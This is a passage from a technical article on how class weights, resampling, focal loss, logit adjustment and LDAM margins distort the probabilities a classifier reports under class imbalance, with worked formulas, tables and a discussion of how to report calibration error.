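reweighted ECE = Σ_m (W_m / W) · |acc_w(B_m) − conf_w(B_m)|

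W_m is the total weight in bin m, W is the total weight of the test set, and acc_w and conf_w are weighted averages.

Suppose a balanced test set has 5,000 sick and 5,000 healthy people, and the target prevalence is 1%. Each sick person gets a weight of 0.02 and each healthy person 1.98. The sign appears in 550 of the sick, whose weights add up to 11, and in 50 of the healthy, whose weights add up to 99. The weighted frequency of disease among people with the sign is therefore 11/110, or 10%, as it would be in a population with 1% prevalence.

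Reweighting changes only the population for which the test measures calibration. If the model's probabilities describe a different class mix, they first have to be converted with the prior-shift formula. Both steps assume label shift.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw_i)² / Σw_i², which is about 5,100 for the balanced test set of 10,000 above. If a test set with 100 sick and 9,900 healthy people is reweighted to a balanced mix, its effective sample size is only about 400, because each sick person has a weight of 50. Reweighting cannot correct for a class that is missing from the test set.

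A researcher who does not know the future class mix can repeat the calculation for several possible mixes. In *Revisiting Long-tailed Image Classification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) drew test sets in which different classes were the most common and measured accuracy on each. The accuracy of a plain cross-entropy network trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 ranged from 46% to 89% across these test sets. ECE can vary similarly.

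### Grouping by predicted class and by true class

Calibration figures for each class depend on how the examples are grouped. Suppose a model labels 100 images "nevus" with 70% confidence, and 70 of them are nevi while 30 are melanomas. If we group the images by predicted class, the model is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy. If we group them by true class, its confidence is still 70%, but its accuracy is 100% on the nevi and 0% on the melanomas, so it seems underconfident on nevi and overconfident on melanomas.

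When cases are grouped by true class instead of by predicted probability, the frequency of melanoma among the melanomas is always 100%, so any model that gives some melanomas a probability below 100% appears to underestimate the risk. This grouping can measure recall but cannot test calibration. The weights in the previous section also depend on the true class, but they only change the population, and cases are still grouped by the model's confidence.

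#### The stratified Brier score

The same distinction affects an influential claim about rare classes. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, found that models trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probabilities of minority-class cases, even when overall calibration looks good. Prati and Johari credit them with the stratified Brier score, which averages the squared error separately for each true class:

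BS₊ = average of (1 − p)² over the positives

BS₋ = average of p² over the negatives

The overall Brier score is π · BS₊ + (1 − π) · BS₋. At 1% prevalence, a constant forecast of 1% is perfectly calibrated, but its BS₊ is 0.99², or about 0.98. The table compares it with three other forecasts, two of which use the scan sign.

| Forecast | BS₊ (sick) | BS₋ (healthy) | Brier score at 1% prevalence | Calibrated at 1% prevalence? |
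|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | Yes |
| 10% with the sign, 0.9% without | 0.963 | 0.0002 | 0.0098 | Yes |
| 92% with the sign, 47% without | 0.248 | 0.230 | 0.230 | No |
| Always 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | No |

BS₊ improves with each row, and the most absurd forecast has the best value. A high BS₊ is therefore not evidence that a model underestimates risk. To show underestimation, a researcher would need to find that disease is more common than predicted among people with similar predictions, or that the calibration intercept is positive.

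Wallace and Dahabreh's remedy is to draw many balanced bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement), calibrate a model on each and average the results. They report much better performance on minority cases with little effect on overall calibration. Models calibrated on balanced samples give probabilities for a balanced population, so BS₊ falls, as expected from the prior-shift formula. The small effect on overall calibration is plausible if the inputs nearly determine the class, because the class mix then hardly matters. With a weak predictor such as the scan sign, the same change raises the overall Brier score more than twentyfold.

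Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016), in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, trained ensembles of decision trees on 36 two-class datasets, using both samples with the original class mix and rebalanced samples. The rebalanced ensembles had lower Brier scores on the minority class, as Wallace and Dahabreh had found, but reliability diagrams showed that they overestimated its probabilities. The curves for the ensembles with the original mix were close to the diagonal on 21 of the datasets. Collell and colleagues call the stratified score potentially misleading because the Brier score favors extreme probabilities. It does so only when computed on a single true class, since the overall Brier score is proper, meaning that predicting the true probability gives the best expected score.

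The stratified score still shows how close a model's probabilities are to the true labels within each class. BS₊ and BS₋ each cover a single true class, so the class mix does not affect them, and Prati and Johari compare them to recall and specificity. If two models are calibrated for the same mix, the one with the lower BS₊ separates the sick from the healthy better. In the table, using the sign lowers BS₊ from 0.980 to 0.963, but the score stays high because a weak sign gives little information about most sick people.

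### What a study should report

Accuracy and calibration figures are comparable only if they come from the same outputs on the same class mix. A study may subtract the log class shares to choose a class but compute ECE from the original probabilities, in which case the two figures describe different sets of predictions. A study should state the class mix of the test set, the mix its probabilities describe, and any conversion it applied before computing each figure.

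A paper that reports calibration error should give the formula, including the number and type of bins, any cutoff, and whether the measure covers all predicted probabilities or only the highest one for each example. For class-wise results, it should also give the number of test examples per class and an estimate of the error that chance alone would produce. Researchers can get that estimate by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from the model's own probabilities and recomputing the measure. The paper should also report a Brier score or log loss, and how it was normalized, to help identify forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative.

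Publishing the predicted probabilities with the true labels would let readers compute any of these figures for their own class mix. Berta and colleagues did this for nearly 2,000 experiments, and the files take up 1.7 gigabytes.

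## How class weights change the probabilities a model reports

The class weights used in training determine which class mix a model's probabilities should describe. Because cross-entropy is a proper loss, we can derive how far those probabilities will be off at the natural class mix, along with a formula that corrects them. The derivation assumes that training comes close to minimizing the expected loss, so a large network that memorizes its training set may behave differently.

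### The minimizer of weighted cross-entropy

Let w_y be the weight that reweighting gives to class y. For an input with true class probabilities q_y, the expected loss is

−Σ_y w_y · q_y · log p_y

The products w_y · q_y do not sum to one, but dividing them by their total turns them into a probability distribution:

r_y = w_y · q_y / Σ_j w_j · q_j

Apart from a constant factor, the expected loss is now −Σ r_y log p_y, which is the ordinary cross-entropy for an input whose true class probabilities are r. Because cross-entropy is proper, the best prediction is p = r. An ideally trained model therefore reports class probabilities proportional to each class's weight times its true probability.

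With two classes, weighting multiplies the odds by the ratio of the weights. Suppose the weight for disease is 99 times the weight for health. A true probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which become 1 to 1, so the model reports 50%. It reports a true 10% as 92% and a true 50% as 99%.

The prior-shift formula gave the same 92% when it converted a patient's 10% risk at 1% prevalence to a balanced mix. The two results agree because inverse-frequency weights, w_y = 1/π_y, make the reported probability proportional to q_y / π_y, which is the correction for a balanced mix. More generally, a model trained with weights w_y gives correct probabilities for a population whose class shares are proportional to w_y · π_y. A model trained with inverse-frequency weights therefore gives correct probabilities on a balanced test set but overestimates the risk of a rare disease in a clinic.

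Weights also change decisions, but changing the decision threshold is a simpler way to get the same result. An ideal model with a weight ratio of 99 and a 50% threshold flags the same patients as an unweighted one with a 1% threshold. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018) argue in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the training loss describes the noise in the labels, and that a separate utility function should describe how harmful each mistake is. They warn that scaling the loss by inverse class frequency can cause severe overfitting when labels are noisy.

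The derivation treats each input separately, which is reasonable for a flexible model. A simple model, such as a straight line fitted to curved data, can't fit every input well, and the weights affect where it makes errors. Inputs that resemble the rare class count for more in the fit, so the model's probabilities can change by more than the formula predicts.

### Over- and undersampling

Random oversampling repeats examples of rare classes, and random undersampling discards examples of common ones. Let w_y be the average number of times each class-y example appears in the resampled data. The class shares become proportional to w_y · π_y, while the distribution within each class stays the same. In large samples, resampling therefore has the same target as weighting the loss by w_y. For example, keeping every sick patient but only one in ten healthy patients corresponds to giving sick patients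 ten times the weight of healthy ones.

Class weighting, undersampling and oversampling differ in small samples. Undersampling HAM10000 to 115 images per class would leave 805 of its 10,015 images. Oversampling would show the network each dermatofibroma image 58 times for every time it shows each nevus image, which makes the dermatofibromas easy to memorize. In *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) chose weights over resampling for reasons like these.

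### A test on chest X-rays

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested the predicted distortion on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were labeled as pneumonia. They gave pneumonia cases a weight w and the other cases 1 − w, with w set to 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99, so each pneumonia case counted 1, 9 or 99 times as much as each other case. They based their experiment on an earlier pneumonia detector that had used a weight of about 0.99.

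The researchers trained 400 networks on different splits of the data and stopped training each one when its loss on validation images no longer improved. For each X-ray, they averaged the predictions of 80 networks that had not trained on it. They repeated this for each class weight. They then sorted the predictions into ten equal groups and compared the average prediction in each group with its pneumonia rate.

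With equal weights, the predictions matched the observed rates. With weights of 0.9 and 0.99, they were increasingly too high, and for all three weights the results closely followed the curve that the theory predicts:

p = w · q / (w · q + (1 − w) · (1 − q))

Solving for q gives the correction:

q = (1 − w) · p / ((1 − w) · p + w · (1 − p))

At w = 0.99, the formula turns a reported 50% back into 1%. The corrected predictions were close to the observed pneumonia rates. Unlike fitted corrections, the formula needs no extra data, because the researcher already knows w. Caplin and colleagues prove that it holds for any smooth, strictly proper two-class loss, including squared error, and extend it to several classes.

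The experiment supports the derivation, but its conditions were favorable. Early stopping limited memorization, and averaging many networks reduced the overconfidence of individual ones. A single network might need a further correction for overconfidence. Caplin and colleagues suggest that averaging helps explain why the corrected predictions were well calibrated. They also note that reweighting and resampling can affect what a network learns, so one could yield a calibrated model where the other does not.

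### Weights weaker than inverse frequency

Many practitioners use weights weaker than inverse frequency, commonly the inverse square root of class size. On HAM10000, which has 58 nevi for every dermatofibroma, this gives a dermatofibroma 7.6 times the weight of a nevus. The model's probabilities then correspond to a population with 7.6 nevi per dermatofibroma, which is between the original mix and a balanced one.

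The class-balanced loss of Cui and colleagues has an adjustable strength. They reason that additional examples of a class are increasingly redundant, and they model a class as a region of volume N in which each example covers one unit. A new example either falls entirely inside the part already covered or adds a full unit. The expected covered volume after n examples is the "effective number" of examples:

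E_n = (1 − β^n) / (1 − β), with β = (N − 1) / N

The weight for a class with n training examples is the inverse of its effective number of samples, (1 − β) / (1 − β^n). Setting β = 0 gives every class the same weight, and as β approaches 1, the weights approach inverse frequency. In practice, researchers use one β for all classes and choose it by trial.

The table shows the effect for two classes with 500 and 5 training examples, the sizes of the largest and smallest classes in long-tailed CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100. The last column applies the weighted cross-entropy formula to an input with a 10% probability of the small class under the training mix.

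| β | Weight of the small class relative to the large one | Class mix the probabilities describe (large to small) | Reported probability when the true one is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 to 1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 41 to 1 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 4.9 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.999 | 79 | 1.3 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 98 | 1.02 to 1 | 92% |

The choice of β can therefore change a reported probability from 21% to 90%. Cui and colleagues chose β by classification error and did not report calibration. The best value varied between datasets. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, β = 0.9999 combined with focal loss cut the error from 29.6% to 25.4%. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with the same ratio, weighted cross-entropy with β = 0.99 left the error almost unchanged, and β = 0.999 raised it from 61.7% to 67.3%.

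The CIFAR-100 result is surprising because the test set is balanced, and β = 0.999 gives weights close to the ideal for a balanced test. Cui and colleagues suggest that narrowly defined classes contain fewer distinct kinds of image, so they need a smaller β. Another possibility is that large weights make the network harder to train.

### Deferred reweighting

*Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for the second explanation. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which half the classes had one-hundredth as many images as the rest, using class-balanced weights throughout training raised the error from 61% to 79%. Cao and colleagues also compared the networks' learned features, the internal values from which the last layer computes its logits. Before the final stage of training, networks trained with weights or resampling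 had worse features than those trained with neither.

Cao and colleagues' remedy, deferred reweighting, starts with an unweighted loss and adds class weights only when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, drops for the last time. The network first learns its features from all the data and then mostly adjusts the boundaries between classes. On iNaturalist 2018, which has 437,513 training photographs in 8,142 categories, this schedule cut the error of plain cross-entropy on a balanced test from 42.9% to 36.3%. They say that why it works is not fully clear.

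Deferred reweighting, which applies the class weights only in the final stage of training, makes it harder to tell which class mix the probabilities reflect. The loss in that stage has the same minimizer as if the weights had been applied from the start, but the updates are small, and training may end before the network reaches it. The probabilities could then lie between those for the training mix and the weighted mix. The formula would overcorrect them, so a study that uses deferred reweighting should check calibration on validation data.

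### Focal loss as a weight that depends on the prediction

The factor (1 − p_y)^γ in focal loss acts as a weight that depends on the model's prediction. Training can lower the loss by changing this weight as well as by improving the prediction, so the loss is not proper.

The minimizer follows from the slope of the loss. For cross-entropy with a fixed weight, the slope with respect to p_y is −w_y / p_y. For focal loss, it is −φ(p_y) / p_y, where

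φ(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · p · log p

At the minimum, q_y · φ(p_y) / p_y must be equal for all classes with a nonzero probability. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one class to another would lower the expected loss. Reported probabilities are therefore proportional to φ(p_y) · q_y, and φ takes the place of the class weight. No simple formula gives p in terms of q, but the reverse is easy. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that this map recovers the true probabilities from an ideally trained model:

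q_y = (p_y / φ(p_y)) / Σ_j (p_j / φ(p_j))

In the earlier two-class example with γ = 2, φ is about 0.24 at 70% and 1.00 at 30%. Dividing 0.70 by 0.24 and 0.30 by 1.00, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, turns the reported 70% into 91%.

The next table compares focal loss with fixed class weights for a rare class in a two-class problem.

| True probability of the rare class | Reported with a weight ratio of 9 | Reported with a weight ratio of 99 | Reported with focal loss, γ = 2 |
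|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% | 31% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 69% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 85% |

Class weights raise every probability of the rare class, while focal loss pulls probabilities towards 50%. At low prevalence, focal loss therefore still exaggerates the risk of disease, as the first row shows. In the calibration regressions, a fixed weight changes the intercept and leaves the slope at 1, but focal loss with γ = 2 gives a slope of about 2.7. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) shows that, for two classes, the correction map for focal loss is nearly the same as temperature scaling with a fixed temperature below 1.

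Focal loss is classification-calibrated, so it has no built-in tendency to favor rare classes. In Cui and colleagues' experiments on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, focal loss alone gave errors between 29.6% and 30.4%, compared with 29.6% for cross-entropy. Practitioners often add class weights to focal loss. For an ideal softmax model, the correction then involves applying the map above, then dividing by the class weights and rescaling.

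Newer losses, such as the one in *Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning* (Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues, 2026), use a weight that depends on both the size of the class and the predicted probability. Such a loss does not correspond to any single class mix, so dividing the model's outputs by a fixed weight for each class cannot correct them.

#### When focal loss improves calibration

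Focal loss can lower ECE in practice even though it is not proper. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found that it produced better-calibrated image networks than cross-entropy. Komisarenko and Kull attribute this to two offsetting errors. Networks trained with cross-entropy are often overconfident on new data, while focal loss encourages underconfidence on the training data, so its predictions on new data can end up close to well calibrated.

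Experiments by Charoenphakdee and colleagues on CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size, fit this explanation. Plain cross-entropy (γ = 0) gave the lowest ECE for an 8-layer network, γ = 1 for a 20-layer network, and γ = 2 for a 110-layer network. When they kept only a tenth of the training data, the best γ for the 110-layer network rose to 3. Larger networks and smaller datasets both encourage overconfidence, so a larger γ is needed to offset it.

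The correction map improved ECE on SVHN, a larger set of house-number photographs, but made it worse on CIFAR-10 with standard training. The map assumes an ideally trained model, so if overfitting has already canceled the underconfidence, applying the map makes the model overconfident again. In further tests on 30 datasets, cross-entropy did better than focal loss on most, and the map brought focal loss to a comparable ECE.

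These results give little reason to expect focal loss to fix calibration on rare classes. The offset depends on the network and the amount of data, but one γ applies to every class, and a tail class with few examples may need a larger γ than a head class. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that, with many classes, focal loss can even make an ideal model overconfident on inputs where its highest probability is low.

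### Networks that fit every training example

The derivation assumes that inputs have uncertain labels, but a training set usually contains each image once, with one label. For such an image, q_y is effectively 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. A large network can fit all these labels. A model with zero training loss is optimal under any weights, so the weights no longer determine what it predicts for new images.

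Theory suggests that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, prolonged training of a linear model with cross-entropy leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on each side. Class weights don't affect this boundary because it depends on where the examples are.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave similarly. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images of each and weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had largely disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison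 is inexact because each differently weighted model was a majority vote of nine networks.

One of their experiments tested the formula directly. They flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, so a clear picture of a cat had a 5% chance of being labeled "dog". With a weight ratio of 256 in favor of dogs, the formula predicts that the model will report a 93% probability of "dog" for such a picture and label nearly everything a dog. But the networks had memorized the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the weights had little effect on the share of images they put in each category.

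Byrd and Lipton also found that resampling and reweighting can have different effects. Removing training images of one class made the networks favor the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. The two methods have the same target in large samples, but discarding examples also changes which ones a network can memorize.

These results concern decisions, not calibration. If the logits are very large, a weight could shift them by a few units without changing many decisions. But such a network would report probabilities near 0 or 1, and its overconfidence would probably be a larger problem than the effect of the weights.

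#### Early stopping and regularization

Byrd and Lipton had to train much longer than usual before the effect vanished completely. BERT, a language model that practitioners typically fine-tune for three or four passes, needed more than 100. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied what weights do before that point. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples for each of two classes and 10 for each of two others. Without weights, the network separated the two large classes by step 40 but needed 183 steps to separate the small ones. With inverse-frequency weights, it made similar progress on all four classes by step 70.

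Zhao and Thrampoulidis reproduce this pattern in a simplified mathematical model. Without weights, distinctions between small classes take longer to learn than distinctions between large classes, by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance ratio. Inverse-square-root weights make these times nearly equal, which changes the order of learning but not the final solution. The model only approximates a real network because it uses squared error instead of cross-entropy and lets the features of each training example vary freely.

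Early stopping can also bring a network closer to the conditions that the derivation requires. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, with a well-chosen stopping time, even a model with more parameters than examples approaches the true probabilities as the sample grows. The proof applies to unweighted logistic regression and requires the model to have the right form. If a similar result holds with weights, a model stopped at the right time should approach the weighted minimizer. This would be consistent with the chest X-ray results, since Caplin and colleagues stopped training early.

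Regularization, which discourages overly complex solutions, has less consistent effects. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, restored some of the influence of class weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, also preserved some influence, but they could not establish why. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirmed the L2 result for classes of equal size but found no such benefit for imbalanced classes.

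In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later traced this fading influence to the solutions that gradient descent favors among all those that fit the training data. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the earlier findings all concern losses that, like cross-entropy, shrink exponentially as the model's score for the correct class grows. The influence therefore does not fade with every loss.

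Weights often still matter under normal training. Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from a film review dataset and trained a text classifier on the rest. Inverse-frequency weights cut the error on negative reviews from 71% to 42% and raised the error on positive ones from 3% to 5%. But if the influence of weights depends on the stopping time and the L2 penalty, then the class mix that the predicted probabilities correspond to also depends on them.

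The correction formula can therefore make probabilities less accurate if the weights have lost their effect. Suppose a network trained with a weight ratio of 99 reports a 50% probability of disease for a group of patients, half of whom are sick. The formula would change this correct probability to 1%. Before using it, a researcher should compare the raw and corrected probabilities with observed frequencies on validation data, as Caplin and colleagues did with their X-rays.

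## How class margins change the probabilities a model reports

Because class weights can lose their effect, some researchers adjust the logits inside the loss instead. Logit adjustment adds the logarithm of the class share to every logit, while the label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM) subtracts a margin from the true class's logit only. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) groups such methods together and notes that they are sometimes hard to tell apart, but their effects on calibration differ greatly. An ideal model trained with logit adjustment gives correct probabilities for a known class mix, which a simple formula converts to any other mix, whereas one trained with LDAM does not give correct probabilities for any class mix.

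### Logit adjustment and Balanced Softmax

With π_y as the share of class y in the training data, the loss of Menon and colleagues is

loss = −log [ exp(z_y + log π_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j + log π_j) ]

This is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the adjusted logits, z_y + log π_y. Because cross-entropy is proper, an ideally trained model's adjusted logits give the true class probabilities under the training mix, q_y. It follows that

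π_y · exp(z_y) ∝ q_y, and therefore exp(z_y) ∝ q_y / π_y

The last expression is the prior-shift correction for a balanced mix, so the network's own logits, without any adjustment, give probabilities for data in which all classes are equally common. Adding back the log of each class's share of the training data gives probabilities for the training mix, which is also the population's mix if the training data are a random sample.

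Suppose a disease affects 1% of the training population and a patient's true risk is 10%. Applying the softmax directly to the logits gives 92%, while first adding the log of each class's training share to its logit gives 10%. For a clinic with 3% prevalence, adding the logs of 3% and 97% instead gives 25%. All three figures come from the same trained network, so its ECE depends on which one a researcher computes and on the class mix of the test set.

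Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, proposed the same loss under the name Balanced Softmax. They present it as a correction for the difference in class proportions between training and testing. Using class counts instead of class shares adds the same constant to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) accordingly treats the two names as synonyms.

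The loss can also be written in terms of differences between logits:

loss = log [ 1 + Σ_(j≠y) (π_j / π_y) · exp(z_j − z_y) ]

In this form, each pair of classes has a margin of log(π_j / π_y). On HAM10000, for an image of a dermatofibroma, the dermatofibroma logit must exceed the nevus logit by an extra 4.1, the logarithm of 58. For an image of a nevus, the margin is −4.1. Because the two margins are equal and opposite, they amount to a constant shift of the logits.

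Menon and colleagues note that training with these offsets is equivalent to training an ordinary model and subtracting the log shares afterwards, at least when the loss has a single minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, so the two methods can produce different models. On four long-tailed image datasets, training with the offsets gave a balanced error 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points lower than subtracting them after training. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, the balanced error was 61.6% with plain cross-entropy and 56.1% when the offsets were included in training.

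The derivation assumes label shift. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* questions this assumption for tail classes, because a few training examples may not represent the variety of inputs the model later receives. Even if the assumption holds for the population, the network has to estimate each class's distribution from its sample, and no class-dependent offset can correct a poor estimate.

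A trained network's probabilities may also differ from the class mix that the derivation predicts. Averaging them over a balanced set of inputs can reveal this, since a calibrated model would give every class the same average. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) builds on this idea by multiplying each class's probability by the class's target share and dividing by the model's average probability for that class. This correction raised the accuracy of twelve published models by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

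### Changing the strength of the adjustment

Menon and colleagues also allow a strength τ, which multiplies the log shares. The adjusted logits are then z_y + τ · log π_y, and the minimizer becomes

exp(z_y) ∝ q_y / π_y^τ

By the prior-shift formula, these probabilities are correct for a population whose class shares are proportional to π_y^(1−τ). The table applies this to a disease that affects 1% of the training population.

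| τ | Prevalence that the bare logits describe | Bare probability for a true 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 99% | 99.9% |

A strength τ above 1 reverses the imbalance, so the bare logits correspond to a population in which nearly everyone is sick. To recover probabilities for the natural class mix, a user has to add τ · log π_y to the logits, because adding only log π_y would correct by the wrong amount.

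If the loss has class weights w_y as well as the offsets, the bare probabilities are proportional to w_y · q_y / π_y^τ. Weights of 1/√π_y with τ = 0.5 therefore produce a balanced mix. Full inverse-frequency weights with full logit adjustment overshoot because each makes the whole correction, so the result is the same as with τ = 2 in the table. Menon and colleagues warn against this combination and against subtracting the log shares from a model that already had them in its loss.

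Ren and colleagues pair Balanced Softmax with a "Meta Sampler" that estimates the best sampling rate for each class. The same formula applies to this full method because sampling rates act like weights. If the offsets use the original class sizes, the logits without the offsets correspond to a balanced class mix only when the sampler draws every class at the same rate relative to its size.

Researchers often choose τ by accuracy on balanced validation data. A best value of 2 could then mean that a reversed class mix suits the test or that the network is overconfident. The prior-shift correction requires calibrated probabilities, so an overconfident network's logits first have to be divided by a temperature. Dividing them by τ and then subtracting the log shares ranks the classes in the same order as subtracting τ times the log shares. If overconfidence is the explanation, dividing the bare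 logits by τ gives the balanced-mix probabilities. Log loss on validation data can distinguish the two explanations, but accuracy cannot, because dividing all the logits by one number never changes which class comes first.

### The LDAM loss and its minimizer

Cao and colleagues derived LDAM from a bound on test error, not from class probabilities. They consider a network that classifies every training example correctly and define a class's margin, γ, as the smallest gap by which any of its examples does so. With two classes of n₁ and n₂ examples, their bound on the balanced error grows with

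1 / (γ₁√n₁) + 1 / (γ₂√n₂)

Shifting the decision boundary widens one margin and narrows the other by the same amount. The bound is lowest when γ₁²√n₁ = γ₂²√n₂, so each class's margin should be proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples in that class. A class with one-hundredth as many examples as another should have a margin about 3.2 times as wide.

The loss encourages these margins by subtracting m_y, a constant times n_y^(−1/4), from the true class's logit:

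loss = −log [ exp(z_y − m_y) / ( exp(z_y − m_y) + Σ_(j≠y) exp(z_j) ) ]

On CIFAR, Cao and colleagues set the constant so that the smallest class has a margin of 0.5. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the largest class then has a margin of 0.16.

To find what an ideal model reports, take two classes and let d = z₁ − z₂ be the difference between their logits. If η is the true probability of class 1, the expected loss is

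η · log(1 + exp(m₁ − d)) + (1 − η) · log(1 + exp(m₂ + d))

Setting the slope to zero and writing r = exp(d) for the reported odds of class 1 gives

η / (1 − η) = r · (1 + r · exp(−m₁)) / (r + exp(−m₂))

Without margins, the fraction equals 1 and the reported odds are the true ones. With margins, the error depends on the input:

- When class 1 is nearly certain, the reported log-odds are too high by m₁.
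- When class 1 is nearly impossible, they are too low by m₂.
- At a true 50%, they are off by half the difference between the margins, (m₁ − m₂)/2.

Changing the class mix shifts the log-odds of every input by the same constant. LDAM's shift instead varies between inputs, from −m₂ to m₁, where m₁ and m₂ are the margins of the two classes. When both margins are positive, its probabilities are therefore not correct for any class mix. Logit adjustment avoids this problem because its margins are equal and opposite, so every input gets the same shift.

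Equal margins push every probability away from 50%. With both margins at 0.5, a model reports a true probability of 90% as about 93%. LDAM, which gives the rare class a larger margin, does not consistently raise that class's probability. With margins of 0.5 for the rare class and 0.16 for the common one, a true 50% chance of the rare class becomes 54%, but a true 10% chance becomes 9%.

Minimizing this loss also produces a poor decision rule for balanced error. An ideal model trained with these margins picks the rare class when that class's true probability exceeds 46%, but at an imbalance ratio of 100, minimizing balanced error requires a threshold of about 1%. Menon and colleagues tested this on two overlapping clusters of synthetic data, one containing 5% of the examples. Logit adjustment came close to the lowest possible balanced error, but LDAM-style margins did not.

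LDAM nevertheless helps on real images. On iNaturalist 2018, it cut the error on a balanced test from 42.9% to 35.4% without class weights. Since the ideal decision rule barely favors rare classes, the gain probably comes from how the margins affect learning from few examples, which the bound addresses. Cao and colleagues also give a version for a known test mix, with margins proportional to (n'_y / n_y)^(1/4), where n'_y is the class's size in the test set. But by the same derivation, the model's predicted probabilities do not match that mix.

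Menon and colleagues combined the two kinds of margin by adding LDAM-style margins to logit adjustment. This lowered the balanced error on iNaturalist from 33.6% to 31.6% but raised it on ImageNet-LT from 48.9% to 51.3%. The combined loss's probabilities are again not correct for any class mix.

With two classes, the distortion is reversible. Menon and colleagues prove that losses of this type have an invertible link between the true probability and the ideal score, and the formula above gives the conversion. Using it requires the exact margins from training and any factor that multiplied the logits.

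### LDAM's scale factor

Training with class margins usually includes a scale factor s that multiplies the logits before the softmax. Cao and colleagues normalize both the network's final features and the weights of its last layer to length 1, so each logit is the cosine of an angle and lies between −1 and 1. This makes the size of a margin easier to choose, but it also limits the probabilities the softmax can produce. Without this factor, the highest possible probability is 45% with ten classes and 7% with 100 classes, so training needs s to make higher probabilities possible.

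The paper does not mention a scale factor, and it reports only error rates, which are the same whether or not the factor is applied to the final outputs. The official repository from Cao, Wei and colleagues has commands for training but no instructions for obtaining probabilities. The sentiment-analysis library PyABSA includes a copy of the loss with s = 30 and a note that the value follows the official code. In that copy, the loss function itself subtracts the margin and then multiplies by s, as it does in TorchEEG, a library for brain recordings.

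In these versions, the network outputs unscaled cosines, so a user who applies the softmax without first multiplying by the scale gets nearly uniform probabilities. By contrast, the normalized layer in the object-detection library MMDetection has a built-in scale, set to 20 by default, so its outputs need no further multiplication.

Restoring the scale does not correct the probabilities. The loss multiplies both the logits and the margins by the scale, so margins of 0.5 and 0.16 become 15 and 4.7. The table shows the probabilities an ideal two-class model would output for the rare class at an imbalance ratio of 100.

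| True probability of the rare class | No scale factor in training | Trained with s = 30, scale applied to the outputs | Trained with s = 30, scale left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 42% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.1% | 44% |
| 50% | 54% | 99.4% | 54% |
| 90% | 93% | over 99.99% | 64% |
| 99% | 99.4% | over 99.99% | 66% |

With the scale applied, the ideal model is extremely overconfident. Its output jumps from 18% at a true probability of 49% to 99.4% at a true 50%, much like the output of a model trained with the hinge loss, which shows only which class is more probable. Cao and colleagues designed LDAM as a smooth replacement for a hinge loss with class-dependent margins. A real network has limited data and regularization, so it will not follow the table exactly, but the outputs with and without the scale err in opposite directions. Whether a study that measures ECE on long-tailed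 CIFAR finds LDAM overconfident or underconfident can therefore depend on whether it applies the scale.

### Additive and multiplicative adjustments

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three kinds of adjustment in one formula, the vector-scaling loss:

loss = −w_y · log [ exp(a_y · z_y + b_y) / Σ_j exp(a_j · z_j + b_j) ]

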